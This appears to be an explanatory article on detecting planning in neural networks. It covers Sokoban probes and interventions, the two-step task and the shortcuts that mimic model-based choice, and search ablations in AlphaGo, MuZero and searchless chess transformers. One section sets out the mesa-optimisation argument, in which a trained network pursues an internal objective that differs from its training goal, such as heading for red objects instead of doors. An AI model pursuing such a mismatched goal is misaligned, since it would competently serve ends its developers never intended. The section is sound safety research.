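# Testing whether a neural network plans internally: extra thinking time, search ablations and mechanistic evidence

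## What planning means for a neural network

In artificial intelligence, planning means choosing an action by generating possible sequences of actions and assessing their predicted consequences. Chess programs and route finders plan because programmers wrote the procedure for them. A neural network instead acquires its behaviour through training, which adjusts the network's weights, often millions of numbers, until its outputs score well on some task. Some trained networks act as if they had worked out their next moves in advance, but it is hard to establish whether training has produced a planning procedure inside them or something that only resembles one from outside.

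Two neural networks can choose the same move in different ways. In Sokoban, a puzzle in which a player pushes boxes onto marked squares, suppose a box stands next to a marked square at the mouth of a narrow corridor, and another box is still inside the corridor. Both networks push the first box aside. This is correct because a box on that square would seal the corridor. One network is a reactive policy, which maps situations to actions using learned associations and does not consider future courses of action. It makes the push because training has tied this arrangement of walls and boxes to that action. The other network computes a route into the corridor, computes that a box in the mouth would block the route, and selects the push for that reason. An observer who sees only the move cannot tell the networks apart. Watching a hundred similar levels may not help either, since the same learned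 association can cover all of them.

Lindsey and colleagues gave Claude 3.5 Haiku the first line of a rhyming couplet, ending in "grab it", and found internal activity for "rabbit" and "habit" before the model produced any of the next line. When they suppressed the activity for "rabbit", the line ended in "habit" instead. In *Detecting and Characterizing Planning in Language Models*, Nainani, Watts and colleagues (2025) gave a variant of the same first line to a smaller model, Gemma-2-2B. Its next line also ended in "habit", but they found nothing inside the model that both represented the word early and shaped the words leading up to it. Both models produced a rhyme, but only Claude 3.5 Haiku seems to have had the rhyme ready in advance.

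### How one push can ruin a Sokoban level

Most of the research uses a version of Sokoban with an 8-by-8 playable area, four boxes and four targets. The player moves up, down, left or right by one square. Moving into a box pushes it one square in the same direction, unless a wall or another box is in the way, in which case nothing moves. The player cannot pull boxes. Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, trained a network on these rules with a reward of 1 for each box pushed onto a target, −1 for each box pushed off one, 10 for completing the level and −0.01 for every step. An unfinished episode ends after about 120 steps.

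The level below has two boxes instead of four and follows a pattern that Bush and colleagues used for a set of test levels. The player is `@`, boxes are `$`, targets are `.` and walls are `#`.

```
#########
#   #####
#   #####
#@ $. $.#
#   #####
#########
```

Pushing the nearer box right puts it on a target and earns an immediate reward, but makes the level unsolvable. The box now blocks the mouth of the corridor. The player can't pass it or pull it back, and can only push it further until it hits the far box and stops. To win, the player has to walk round below the nearer box, push it up one square, enter the corridor and push the far box onto its target. The player then has to come back out, walk round above the nearer box, push it back down, and push it into the mouth. The whole solution takes 18 moves. Pushing the nearer box up two squares instead of one would leave it permanently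 stuck in a corner.

### Policies, values and models

Researchers usually train Sokoban networks by reinforcement learning: the network acts, collects rewards, and the training process adjusts the weights so that rewarded behaviour becomes more likely. At each step the network outputs a policy, which assigns a probability to every available action given what the network has observed so far. It often outputs a value estimate as well, a prediction of the total reward still to come. Guez, Mirza and colleagues (2019), in *An Investigation of Model-Free Planning*, define that total as

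G_t = R_t + γR_{t+1} + γ²R_{t+2} + …

where R_t is the reward at time t and the discount factor γ, at most 1, makes later rewards count for less. With γ = 0.97, the figure that Bush and colleagues used, the 18-move solution above is worth about 7.4 at the start and the ruinous push about 1, leaving the small penalty for each step aside. A network with accurate values therefore has reason to avoid the push. Accurate values are not planning in themselves, though, since a network can learn by association that a blocked corridor goes with low rewards.

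Model-based methods give the learning system a model of its environment, which predicts the situation and reward that will follow from an action. Programmers may supply the model, or the system may learn it. Model-free methods use no such model and adjust the policy and the value estimate directly from the rewards the system receives. *On the Role of Planning in Model-Based Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Hamrick, Friesen and colleagues, 2020) distinguishes two uses of a model. In decision-time planning, the system uses the model to choose its next action, as DeepMind's MuZero does with tree search, which explores branching sequences of moves. In background planning, the system uses the model during training to improve the policy. The question of whether a trained network plans internally concerns decision-time planning.

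Architecture also affects how a network can plan. A feed-forward network passes its input through a fixed series of layers once and then produces an output. A recurrent network keeps an internal state and repeatedly applies the same layers to it, so it can carry an unfinished computation from one step to the next. *Searching for Search*, an essay from the AI safety company Conjecture, points out that a feed-forward network has a hard limit on the number of consecutive steps it can compute, and that if a procedure needs the same subroutine five times, training has to build it separately in five places.

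### Why the difference matters

Associations serve well where new situations resemble those in training. A planner can work out an answer for a level that resembles nothing it has met, as long as its predictions about the consequences of moves still hold. Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues (2019), in *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems*, turn this into a small model of when training should favour internal search. Suppose that an environment contains N kinds of situation, each of which needs its own policy, and that training can spend P bits of optimisation, where one bit halves the set of candidate policies. Building a search procedure that contributes x bits in every situation costs f(x). The rest of the budget goes into ready-made responses and has to stretch over all N situations, so each situation receives

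(P − f(x))/N + x.

If the cost is proportional, f(x) = cx, this sum grows with x whenever N is larger than c, so search has the advantage over ready-made responses only when there are enough situations. Hubinger and colleagues call this a toy model with questionable assumptions, and it leaves out whether training can reach a search procedure. Training improves a network in small steps, and a search procedure may bring no benefit until most of it is in place.

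"Risks from Learned Optimization" calls a system an optimiser if it searches internally through possible outputs or plans for those that score high on an objective represented inside the system. Behaviour alone is not enough to qualify. A bottle cap keeps water in a bottle, but it is not an optimiser, because the person who designed it did the optimising. The paper calls a network that training has turned into an optimiser a mesa-optimiser. The safety concern is that such a network has its own objective, which is not guaranteed to match the objective of training. For example, a network might learn to reach doors in mazes where every door is red. In mazes with blue doors and other red objects, it might then reliably go to the red objects.

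A reactive policy can also pick up the wrong cue, but planning would make the network more competent at pursuing it, so that it could find its way through an unfamiliar maze to the wrong place. The 2019 paper behind this argument assumes that internal search brings coherent goals with it, but acknowledges in a footnote that it is unclear whether search is either necessary or sufficient for them. The paper also says that the systems of the time did not produce dangerous mesa-optimisers. Evidence of planning in a Sokoban network therefore bears on one premise of the argument, that ordinary training can produce internal planning, but not on whether such planning brings coherent goals.

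### Rival definitions and their evidence

Hamrick and colleagues use the standard definition from model-based reinforcement learning, in which planning means using a learned or given model to construct imagined trajectories. Anyone who reads MuZero's code can see that it plans in this sense. Model-free networks should not be ruled out by their design alone, because "model-free" describes how engineers built and trained a network, not what its weights contain. *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels* (Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues, 2025) examined a Sokoban network that had learned without a model and found weights that encode how each action changes a position, which is part of a model of the game. Anyone who requires an explicit model then has to explain why one that training produced should not count.

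Guez and colleagues object to the emphasis on mechanism. They ask whether a definition should deny that a deep network is effectively planning if it has learned from examples to emulate a planning process almost perfectly. They take what they call a behaviourist approach and look for three properties that a planner ought to show. It should generalise to new situations in an environment with an enormous number of possible layouts, learn from relatively little data, and perform better with additional thinking time. Researchers can measure all three without examining the network's internals. Learning from little data is weaker evidence, because it describes training and is only indirectly related to how the finished network picks a move. Improvement with thinking time is more direct evidence, since a fixed association has no obvious use for extra time. Bush and colleagues still regard such results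 as incomplete, because some other mechanism might produce the same behaviour in the environments that researchers studied.

Bush and colleagues also focus on mechanism, but they don't require an explicit model. They say an agent plans if it forms plans, evaluates them by predicting their consequences, and is influenced by them when it acts, regardless of how it makes the predictions. Each condition requires evidence from inside the network, which they gathered with two tools used throughout this field.

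A probe is a simple model, usually linear, that researchers train to read a piece of information from a network's activations, the numbers its units produce while it processes an input. In the Sokoban network of Bush and colleagues, each layer has 32 activations for every square of the board. For each square, one of their probes had to predict whether a box would leave it going up, down, left or right, or whether no box would leave it again. The probe has a list of 32 weights for each of the five answers. It multiplies the activations by the weights, adds up the products and picks the answer with the highest total. The probe needs to be this simple because a powerful one could work out the answer from any description of the board, and we would learn little about the network from its success. As a control, Bush and colleagues trained the same kind of probe on the board itself instead of the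 activations, and it did far worse.

A probe can show that information is present in a network, but the network may not use it. A probe may also detect something that merely correlates with its apparent target. *Searching for Search* gives the example of a probe that seems to detect "king safety" in a chess network but may be detecting the number of pieces on the board. To address these problems, researchers can use causal interventions, changing activations inside a running network and checking whether its behaviour changes as predicted. Bush and colleagues, for instance, changed an agent's activations to represent a short route as one it would never take, then checked whether the agent took the longer route. Because a network's features depend on one another, a change large enough to alter a plan may simply break the network, so these experiments need a control with random changes of similar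 size.

Evaluation is the hardest of the three conditions to establish. A probe can show a route on the board and an intervention can show that the agent follows it, but a comparison between routes is harder to detect. Bush and colleagues' evidence for evaluation is mainly examples in which a dead-end route appears among the decoded moves and a better one replaces it.

Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues (2024), in *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban*, draw their main distinction at exactly this point. A plan, for them, is just a sequence of future actions. A network causally represents a plan if a simple model m can predict the action a_k that the agent will take in a future state s_k from the network's present activations z_t,

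a_k ≈ m(z_t, s_k),

and if changing the activations changes the actions in the way m predicts. Search asks for more: the network must generate several candidate plans, evaluate their predicted outcomes and select the best. They studied the same design as Bush and colleagues, the DRC, a recurrent network that Guez and colleagues had introduced. They found a causally represented plan and, with low confidence, no search. Bush and colleagues see in the DRC a strong resemblance to a search that runs forward from the boxes and backward from the targets.

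The two groups disagree less about the network than their wording suggests. If a network represents a plan that causally affects its actions, it meets two of Bush and colleagues' conditions, forming plans and being influenced by them, but this doesn't show whether it evaluates plans. A network could even have such a representation without planning, if it had memorised entire routes for familiar levels and retrieved them by association. The failure to find search is also only weak evidence against it. Taufeeque and colleagues looked for a stored value for each plan and found none, but the DRC might rank plans in a form their probe could not read.

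### Search without a sharp boundary

Planning and association may not be sharply distinct. *Clarifying mesa-optimization*, an essay from the SERI ML Alignment Theory Scholars Program, compares a trained network to a chess grandmaster who has one second to move. The grandmaster probably does little or no real search and relies on heuristics shaped by years of slower searching. The essay predicts that networks will turn out to contain a messy stack of such heuristics with some search-like parts, and that no threshold separates networks that search from networks that do not. Its main reason is that a network has limited space, so one that used its n layers for n steps of tree search would probably play worse than one that filled them with good heuristics.

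Hand-written planners already combine heuristics with search. *Learning to Play* (2026), a textbook on reinforcement learning and games, describes how heuristics steer a classical search towards the branches that look best and score the positions it reaches. Deep Blue, the chess computer that played Garry Kasparov in 1997, worked this way. *Searching for Search* adds that a search can consider things other than moves. Human players often look for threats, since any successful plan has to deal with them. An experimenter who looks for stored sequences of moves would miss a network that searches for threats instead.

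The view that every network searches a little risks fitting any result. To avoid this, *Clarifying mesa-optimization* makes predictions that could turn out to be false. For example, it predicts that a network trained on small knapsack problems (choosing the most valuable set of items within a weight limit) will not rediscover the standard exact methods for solving them. The essay also says that its arguments will need rethinking if architectures change, for example by becoming more recurrent. The DRC is recurrent and can apply the same small operation many times, so the argument from space applies much less to it than to a chess network that computes its move in a single pass.

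## Behavioural tests borrowed from psychology

Psychologists who studied rats could not read a plan from an animal's brain, so they tested for planning by changing one fact in a situation the animal already knew and watching its next choice. An animal that predicts the consequences of its actions can use the new fact at once, whereas one that repeats previously rewarded actions has to try the old action again to learn that it no longer brings a reward. The behaviourist criteria that Guez and colleagues set for networks follow the same approach.

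Edward Tolman and Charles Honzik ran two well-known experiments of this kind in 1930. In the first, rats explored a maze once a day for ten days without finding food at the end, and improved only slowly. On the eleventh day the experimenters put food at the end, and by the next day the rats made about as few wrong turns as rats that had found food from the start. Psychologists call this latent learning because the rats had learned the layout without a reward and used it once they had a reason to. The second was a detour test. Three routes of different lengths led to food, and the two shorter ones shared their last stretch. When the experimenters blocked that stretch, most rats went straight to the longest route instead of trying the second-shortest, which habit would have favoured.

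Neither test transfers easily to a trained network. The barrier was new to Tolman's rats because they knew only one maze, but a Sokoban network has usually trained on a vast number of layouts, many with blocked corridors, so a detour is seldom new to it.

Outcome devaluation changes the value of the reward rather than the route to it. *Simple Plans or Sophisticated Habits?* (Akam, Costa and Dayan, 2015) describes the usual procedure. An animal learns to press one lever for pellets of one flavour and a second lever for pellets of another. The experimenters then pair one flavour with illness, in a different place. When they return the animal to the levers, they deliver no pellets, so it can learn nothing new from pressing. If it now avoids the lever that used to deliver the devalued flavour, it must have connected the lever with the pellet and the pellet with its new value. An animal acting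 from a habit based on past success would treat the two levers alike. The second lever serves as a control, because an animal might press less for other reasons, such as a general loss of motivation. Animals often pass this test early in training but fail it after long practice.

### The two-step task

Devaluation yields one observation for each change of reward. *Model-based influences on humans' choices and striatal prediction errors* (Daw, Gershman and colleagues, 2011) describes a task that repeats the test on every trial. Seventeen people each played 201 trials. On each trial they first chose between two options, A and B, which led to one of two second-stage states, a or b. Option A led to state a 70% of the time (the common transition) and to state b 30% of the time (the rare transition). For B, these percentages were reversed. In the second state they chose between two further options,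 each with its own chance of paying out money. The transition probabilities stayed fixed, but the chances of a payout drifted between 25% and 75%, so people had to keep learning. Participants knew that each first-stage option favoured one of the states, but not which one.

Suppose a learner chooses A, lands in state b through a rare transition and wins. A model-free learner credits A and becomes more likely to choose it again. A model-based learner raises its estimate of b and becomes more likely to switch to B, which leads there more often. In this literature, "model-free" and "model-based" describe how a learner chooses, regardless of how it was trained. The usual measure is the stay probability, the chance that the learner repeats its first choice on the next trial.

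A small calculation shows the difference. To keep it short, give each second-stage state a single option, and let every value start at 0.5. With a learning rate α of 0.5 and a reward r of 1, the model-free learner updates the option it chose:

Q(A) ← (1 − α)Q(A) + αr = 0.75,

while Q(B) stays at 0.5. The model-based learner applies the same update to state b, so that V(b) = 0.75, and then works out both options from the transition probabilities:

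Q(A) = 0.7 × 0.5 + 0.3 × 0.75 = 0.575

Q(B) = 0.3 × 0.5 + 0.7 × 0.75 = 0.675.

Both learners turn values into choices with the same rule, which favours the higher value but leaves some randomness:

P(A) = 1 / (1 + e^(−5(Q(A) − Q(B)))).

The model-free learner repeats A with a probability of 78%, and the model-based learner with 38%. The same steps give the other three cases.

| Previous trial | Model-free stay probability | Model-based stay probability |
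|---|---|---|
| Common transition, reward | 78% | 62% |
| Rare transition, reward | 78% | 38% |
| Common transition, no reward | 22% | 38% |
| Rare transition, no reward | 22% | 62% |

The model-free learner's stay probability depends only on the reward. A reward raises the model-based learner's stay probability by 24 points after a common transition and lowers it by the same amount after a rare one. Researchers treat this interaction between reward and transition as the signature of model-based choice.

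Daw and colleagues found that people showed both patterns, with a clear overall effect of reward and a clear interaction. When they fitted a blend of the two learners to each person's choices, the median weight on the model-based part was 39%. Individuals varied, and the interaction was positive in 10 of the 17.

### A recurrent network with the model-based pattern

Wang, Kurth-Nelson and Botvinick (2018) tested a trained network on the two-step task. They proposed that the brain's dopamine system trains the prefrontal cortex until it can learn by itself. They modelled the cortex as a recurrent network and trained it with model-free reinforcement learning on families of related tasks. They froze the weights before testing, so any adjustment from one trial to the next had to come from the network's changing activations. The network's choices showed the model-based pattern.

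*Learning to reinforcement learn* (Wang, Kurth-Nelson and colleagues, 2016), an earlier report from the same group, describes such an experiment. The common transition had a probability of 75%. One second-stage state gave a reward 90% of the time and the other 10%, and the experimenters chose the better state at random for each episode of ten trials. The network had only 48 recurrent units and received its last action and last reward as inputs. Its stay probabilities fitted the model-based profile, and its performance fell to chance without the reward input.

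The training algorithm had no model of the transitions, yet the trained network switched its choice after a reward that followed a rare transition, as a planner would. Wang and colleagues suspected in 2016 that the network had found a convenient way to represent its situation, and they did not claim that it looked ahead. Akam, Costa and Dayan had published the representation explanation the year before.

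### The same pattern without planning

Akam and colleagues simulated a learner that treats the last trial as a cue. It chooses A after a reward in state a or no reward in state b, and B after a reward in b or no reward in a. Model-free learning can acquire these four responses because each tends to be rewarded over many trials. The learner then switches after a reward that followed a rare transition and stays after one that followed a common transition, so it produces the signature interaction without considering where either option will lead.

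A second simulated learner keeps a running estimate of which state is currently the richer one. Let q be its probability that b is richer, in a version of the task where the richer state pays 80% of the time and the poorer one 20%. After a reward in b, Bayes' rule gives

q′ = 0.8q / (0.8q + 0.2(1 − q)),

which takes q from 0.5 to 0.8. The learner then allows for a small chance that the states have swapped roles. If they swap on average every 50 trials, q ends at about 0.79, and the learner mostly chooses B because it has a fixed response for "b is richer". Akam and colleagues call this a latent-state strategy, since the learner infers a fact that it cannot observe. It collected about as many rewards as the model-based learner, which won on 64.9% of trials against 59.4% for the ordinary model-free one.

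The shortcut works especially well in the 2016 network experiment. If both states are equally likely to be the better one, a single reward in one of them raises the probability that it is the better one to 90%. The transitions never changed between episodes, so the right response to that reward was always the same, and training could store it in the weights. The network's choices are therefore weak evidence of planning. Akam and colleagues grant that an estimate of the hidden state is a kind of world model, but it contains no prediction of what an action will lead to.

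Ji-An and Mattar (2022), in *What do meta-reinforcement learning networks learn in two-stage decision-making?*, tested the rival explanations by training recurrent networks on the task and fitting several kinds of learner to the networks' choices. The model-based and latent-state learners fitted best overall, but only the latent-state learner predicted the choice probabilities from trial to trial. With further training, the networks became more like the latent-state learner. The work is a conference abstract on newly trained networks, so it does not settle how the 2018 network worked, but the result is consistent with what Wang and colleagues suspected.

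Stay probabilities can also show the interaction when the learner ignores transitions, as Akam and colleagues found with an ordinary model-free learner in their simplified task. When a learner strongly prefers one option, that option is usually the better one, and choosing it leads more often to rewarded common transitions and unrewarded rare ones. The high stay probability after these trials therefore partly reflects a preference the learner already had. Adding a term to the analysis for whether the first choice was the better one removed the false signal.

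The original task largely avoids this problem because it is so noisy, but the noise also means that planning helps little. In simulations by Akam and colleagues, the model-based learner won on 55.7% of trials and the model-free learner on 55.8%. *When Does Model-Based Control Pay Off?* (Kool, Cushman and Gershman, 2016) likewise found no gain in accuracy from planning. Making the task more predictable increases the benefit of planning, but it also increases the benefit of the shortcuts.

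Akam and colleagues suggest limiting how much practice subjects get, using recordings of neural activity to tell the strategies apart, or occasionally reversing the transitions. Limiting practice helps little with a network that has learned the task by playing it thousands of times. Reversals are more promising. If A suddenly leads mostly to b, the rule "after a reward in a, choose A" fails, while a planner only has to update its transition probabilities. *The Anterior Cingulate Cortex Predicts Future States to Mediate Model-Based Action Selection* uses such reversals in an animal version of the task.

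Moskovitz, Miller and colleagues (2022), in *A Unified Theory of Dual-Process Control*, trained a network on a version of the task with changing transitions and found both model-based and model-free patterns. However, their network had an input that indicated which transitions were in force, so a table of eight fixed responses instead of four would be enough to produce the model-based pattern. A stricter version would make the network discover each reversal from its own trials.

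### The two-step task for language models

Researchers have also given the task to language models, as a written story with choices. *Using cognitive psychology to understand GPT-3* (2022) interpreted GPT-3's answers as model-based. *CogBench* (2024) turned the task into a score for comparing models, by default across 100 simulated runs of 20 rounds each. It treats choices as model-based if they depend on the second-stage state and reward of the previous trial. The cue learner of Akam and colleagues uses the same two facts, so a high score cannot distinguish planning from a fixed response.

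The same difficulty affects an analysis of Centaur, a language model trained to predict people's choices in psychology experiments. *Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS* (2026) argues that an agent needs three components to perform the task: gradual learning from feedback, a memory that lasts from the first choice to the outcome, and a way to evaluate first choices using the transition structure. The third is unnecessary if performing the task means earning rewards or producing the usual pattern, because the latent-state learner does both without it. Centaur's resemblance to people is also poor evidence of how it chooses, because it was trained to match their choices.

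### An agent that pauses to imagine a path

Thinking time is another behavioural sign of planning, since people tend to hesitate longer before choices that need more working out. *A recurrent network model of planning explains hippocampal replay and human behavior* (Jensen, Hennequin and Mattar, 2024) describes a recurrent agent that can decide at each point whether to move or to imagine a path first. To imagine a path, the agent draws up to eight moves from its own policy and predicts their results with a learned model of the maze. The network then receives the imagined moves as extra input, along with a signal for whether they reached the goal. Each episode lasts 20 seconds of simulated time. An imagined path takes 120 milliseconds and a real move takes 400, so imagining leaves less time to move. The researchers supplied the imagining procedure, and training taught the agent when to use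 it.

Ninety-four people played the same game online, searching a small maze for a hidden goal and then returning to it repeatedly from random starting points. Jensen and colleagues estimated how long each person thought before each move, allowing for the time needed to see the maze and respond. They measured that time in separate episodes that displayed the best route. Both people and agents paused longer when they were far from the goal and before the first move of a new trial.

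Across individual moves, human thinking time correlated modestly with the agent's probability of imagining a path (0.186, or roughly 3% of the variation). Thinking time correlated more strongly with distance to the goal, at 0.272. After the researchers controlled for distance, the agent's correlation fell to 0.070. This was still above chance, even though they had trained the agent to collect rewards, not to match human pauses. But most of the agent's ability to predict human thinking time seems to come from simple features of the maze.

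Experiments on the agent itself give stronger evidence. Jensen and colleagues forced it to imagine a set number of paths after it had first found the goal, then prevented further pauses and counted the moves it took to return to the goal. The more paths it imagined, up to at least 15, the fewer moves it needed. The benefit was much smaller when they withheld the imagined paths from the network but let it run for just as long, so the agent gained mainly from the content of the paths, not the additional processing. Imagining a path that reached the goal also made the agent more likely to take that path's first move, while imagining one that failed made it less likely. Predicted consequences therefore influenced the agent's actions, which is hard to demonstrate in the Sokoban networks, though here the researchers had built the channel for this influence into the agent.

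### Damaging MuZero on the Tower of Hanoi

Andrews, Garibbo and colleagues (2025), in *Uncovering brain-wide planning strategies with deep RL*, used the Tower of Hanoi, a clinical test of planning. The player moves a stack of discs between three pegs, one disc at a time, and may never put a larger disc on a smaller one. A stack of n discs takes at least 2ⁿ − 1 moves, some of which temporarily lead away from the goal. The researchers trained MuZero, which plans with an explicit search, then damaged it by resetting one of its networks to random weights. They compared the results with studies from 1992 and 1995 of patients with brain damage.

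Resetting MuZero's value network, which estimates future reward, barely changed performance on easy and moderate problems but produced around ten times as many errors on the hardest ones. Patients with damage to the prefrontal cortex had also failed mainly on complex problems. Resetting the policy network, which proposes moves, made performance more than ten times worse at every level of difficulty until MuZero had enough simulated continuations to recover. Andrews and colleagues liken this to patients with a shrunken cerebellum, who had needed more time.

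They call the results preliminary, and the second comparison is loose because the cerebellar patients also solved fewer problems in total, whereas the damaged MuZero eventually caught up. More search also compensated for the loss of the value network on hard problems, so needing extra time is not specific to one kind of damage. MuZero is designed to plan, so the experiment can show how its parts contribute to planning but not whether training has created a planner inside a network.

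## Removing search from AlphaGo and its successors

Andrews and colleagues damaged MuZero's networks and kept its search running. In a search ablation, researchers do the opposite. They keep the network intact, switch off the search or give it less time, and measure how much playing strength the program loses. This is easy to do with DeepMind's game-playing programs because programmers wrote the search as separate code that calls the network to suggest moves or evaluate positions.

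### Monte Carlo tree search

In October 2015 AlphaGo beat the European Go champion, Fan Hui, five games to none. A Go position offers about 250 legal moves and a game lasts about 150 moves, so no program can examine every continuation. *Mastering the game of Go with deep neural networks and tree search* (Silver, Huang et al., 2016) describes how two neural networks reduce the search. The policy network gives each legal move a probability, which steers the search towards plausible moves. The value network estimates the outcome from a position, so the search can evaluate a sequence of moves without playing the game to the end.

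Monte Carlo tree search builds a tree with the current position at its root and a branch for each move. For every move a from a position s, it stores the policy network's probability P, the number of visits N, and the average value Q of the positions reached through that move. Each simulation has four steps.

1. **Select.** Starting at the root, the search repeatedly follows the move with the highest score until it reaches the edge of the tree. The score is Q(s, a) + cP(s, a)√(Σ N(s, b)) / (1 + N(s, a)), where the sum runs over all moves b from s and c is a constant. The second term is a bonus for moves that the policy network favours, and it shrinks as a move collects visits. The search picks the opponent's moves in the same way, from the opponent's side.
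2. **Expand.** The search adds the new position to the tree, and the policy network supplies a probability for each legal move there.
3. **Evaluate.** The value network estimates the outcome. AlphaGo averaged this estimate with the result of a rollout, a game that a faster and weaker policy played out to the end.
4. **Back up.** The search adds one visit to every move on the path and includes the new evaluation in each average.

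When the time runs out, AlphaGo plays the move with the most visits from the root.

Suppose the policy network gives move A a probability of 0.8 and move B 0.2, and values run from −1 for a loss to 1 for a win. After nine simulations, A has eight visits and an average value of 0.1, and B has one visit and a value of 0.3. With c = 1, the scores are

A: 0.1 + 0.8 × √9 / (1 + 8) ≈ 0.37

B: 0.3 + 0.2 × √9 / (1 + 1) = 0.60,

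so the next simulation tries B. If B's average then settles at 0.4 and A's stays at 0.1, B receives about 76 of the first 100 simulations. The program plays B, whereas the policy network alone would have played A.

### The network on its own

On a single machine with five seconds per move, AlphaGo had an Elo rating of 2,890. Its policy network, choosing moves without search, was rated 1,517. That was still higher than the strongest open-source Go program, Pachi, which was rated 1,298 with 400,000 simulations per move. A second policy network, which Silver and colleagues had improved through self-play, won 85% of its games against Pachi.

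However, these networks did receive some help from search. In Go, a ladder is a capturing sequence that can run across the whole board. A small hand-written search checked whether a move would start or escape a successful ladder, and AlphaGo's networks received the result as an input.

The search was also weak without the networks, reaching an Elo rating of only 1,457 when it evaluated positions with rollouts alone and used simple patterns in place of the policy network. The search and the networks were therefore far stronger together than either was alone, and the gain from search depends on the network that guides it.

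AlphaGo Zero, the successor that DeepMind presented in 2017, learned entirely from games against itself. A single network produced both move probabilities and values, and it received only the positions of the stones, without the ladder results. Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues, in *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge*, report a rating of 5,185 for the full program at five seconds per move and 3,055 for the network alone. An Elo gap of d points gives the weaker player an expected score of

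1 / (1 + 10^(d/400)).

For the gap of 2,130 points, this comes to about one win in 210,000 games.

Nobody could check that figure by direct play, so it is inferred from results against programs of intermediate strength, assuming that rating differences add up. The formula works reasonably well for smaller gaps. The version of AlphaGo that ran on many machines was rated 250 points above the single-machine version, which predicts a score of 81%, and it won 77% of their games. On the same scale, AlphaGo Zero's network without search was only 89 points behind the version of AlphaGo that had beaten Fan Hui using search and 176 graphics processors.

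The network-only player in this comparison picked the move with the highest probability and ignored the network's value output, so the ablation removed the evaluations along with the search. Ruoss, Delétang and colleagues (2024), in *Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers*, separated the two in chess. They rated AlphaZero, which extended AlphaGo Zero's method to chess and shogi, and Leela Chess Zero, an open-source program built on the same method. Each played in three ways: with 400 simulations per move, with its policy network alone, and with its value network alone. A player using only values has to compare the positions that its legal moves lead to, so it looks one move ahead using the rules of the game.

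| Program and game | What chooses the move without search | Rating without search | Rating with search | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaGo, Go | Policy | 1,517 | 2,890 | 1,373 |
| AlphaGo Zero, Go | Policy | 3,055 | 5,185 | 2,130 |
| AlphaZero, chess | Policy | 1,777 | 2,470 | 693 |
| AlphaZero, chess | Value | 1,992 | 2,470 | 478 |
| Leela Chess Zero, chess | Policy | 2,292 | 2,858 | 566 |
| Leela Chess Zero, chess | Value | 2,418 | 2,858 | 440 |

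In chess, the rating gap between AlphaZero with and without search shrinks by about 200 points when the value network chooses the searchless version's moves. The gaps are much smaller in chess than in Go, but strong chess players often draw, which compresses the ratings, and the search budgets also differed. The smaller gaps therefore do not mean that the chess networks do more planning of their own.

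### Changing the search budget

Researchers can also vary how long the search runs instead of removing it. In *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm*, Silver, Hubert and colleagues (2017) gave different amounts of thinking time to AlphaZero and to Stockfish and Elmo, leading programs for chess and shogi respectively. AlphaZero's rating rose more with additional time than either rival's. It examined about 80,000 chess positions per second, compared with Stockfish's 70 million. Silver and colleagues attribute AlphaZero's efficiency to its network, which focused the search on promising lines.

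AlphaZero's search used the rules of the game to work out where each move led, but MuZero has to learn this. One part of its network turns the observation into an internal state, a second predicts the next state and reward for any action, and a third produces move probabilities and a value from a state. Schrittwieser, Antonoglou and colleagues (2019), in *Mastering Atari, Go, Chess and Shogi by Planning with a Learned Model*, trained it on Go with 800 simulations per move, which took about 0.1 seconds, and then let it search for up to 10 seconds per move. MuZero played better with more time, and it matched AlphaZero across this range even though its search used learned predictions.

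The results were different for Atari video games. Schrittwieser and colleagues trained MuZero with 50 simulations per move. In tests, its average score across 57 games improved slightly up to about 100 simulations, then levelled off and eventually fell a little. It still played well with a single simulation, which leaves the choice to the policy network. They suggest that the policy had "learned to internalise the benefits of search" by the end of training, since MuZero uses search both to choose moves and to produce targets for its network.

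Other explanations also fit the Atari result. Schrittwieser and colleagues suspect that MuZero's predictions were less accurate in Atari than in Go. If so, a longer search would add little, regardless of what the policy had learned. Many of the games may also depend more on quick reactions than on long plans. We would expect only a small loss from removing search if the network had taken over the planning, but also if the search had done little useful planning in the first place.

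A large loss of strength is equally ambiguous, because a Go network that looked three moves ahead internally would still lose badly to the same network combined with thousands of simulations. The ablation measures how much the outer search adds for a particular network, game and search budget, not how much the network looks ahead by itself.

### Training in place of search

More training beforehand can replace some of the search done during a game. *Scaling Scaling Laws with Board Games* (Jones, 2021) measured this trade-off in Hex, where each player tries to connect two opposite sides of the board. Jones trained about 200 AlphaZero models of different sizes on boards from 3 by 3 to 9 by 9, always with a search tree of 64 positions. For the largest board, Jones then took versions saved at different points in training and tested them with trees of 1 to 512 positions.

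Each tenfold increase in training compute let a player keep the same rating with about 15 times less compute during play. This stops when the search tree contains a single position, because there is no search left to remove. Jones had expected that improving play would take much less compute during a game than in training, and was surprised that one could so easily replace the other. Jones's tentative explanation is that a search has to find a good move for only one position, while training has to improve play across all of them.

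*Scaling Laws for a Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Model* (Neumann and Gros, 2022) later found that playing strength grows with training compute in a similar way in Connect Four and Pentago. This supports the relationship between training compute and strength, but not the rate at which training compute can substitute for search.

The Hex results reveal little about how a better-trained network chooses its moves. Jones found that a player with twice its opponent's training compute wins about two-thirds of the games. It would win the same proportion if each player drew one random number per unit of compute and the highest number won. Jones says this agreement may be a coincidence, but it shows that very different mechanisms could produce a smooth relation between compute and strength.

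Ruoss and colleagues went further and trained a chess player that never used a tree search. They took positions from 10 million human games and had Stockfish 16 estimate the chance of winning after every legal move, spending 50 milliseconds on each. This produced 15.3 billion estimates and would have taken a single copy of Stockfish about 8,864 days. They then trained transformers, the type of feed-forward network behind most language models, to predict the estimates from the position and the move. To play, the program runs the network once for each legal move and picks the move with the highest predicted chance of winning.

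The largest model had 270 million parameters and 16 layers. It reached a grandmaster-level rating of 2,895 in fast games against people on the website Lichess. It also solved 95.4% of 10,000 chess puzzles, compared with 95.6% for AlphaZero with 400 simulations. A puzzle counted as solved only if every move was correct. Only 1.33% of the puzzle positions had appeared in training, so the model cannot have memorized most of the answers.

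The model's rating against other programs was only 2,299. Ruoss and colleagues offer three possible reasons. People resign lost games while programs play on. People and programs rarely play each other, so their ratings may not be comparable. The model also makes occasional tactical mistakes, which may be more damaging against programs. In a direct tournament, it was rated more than 400 points below the version of Stockfish that supplied its training data.

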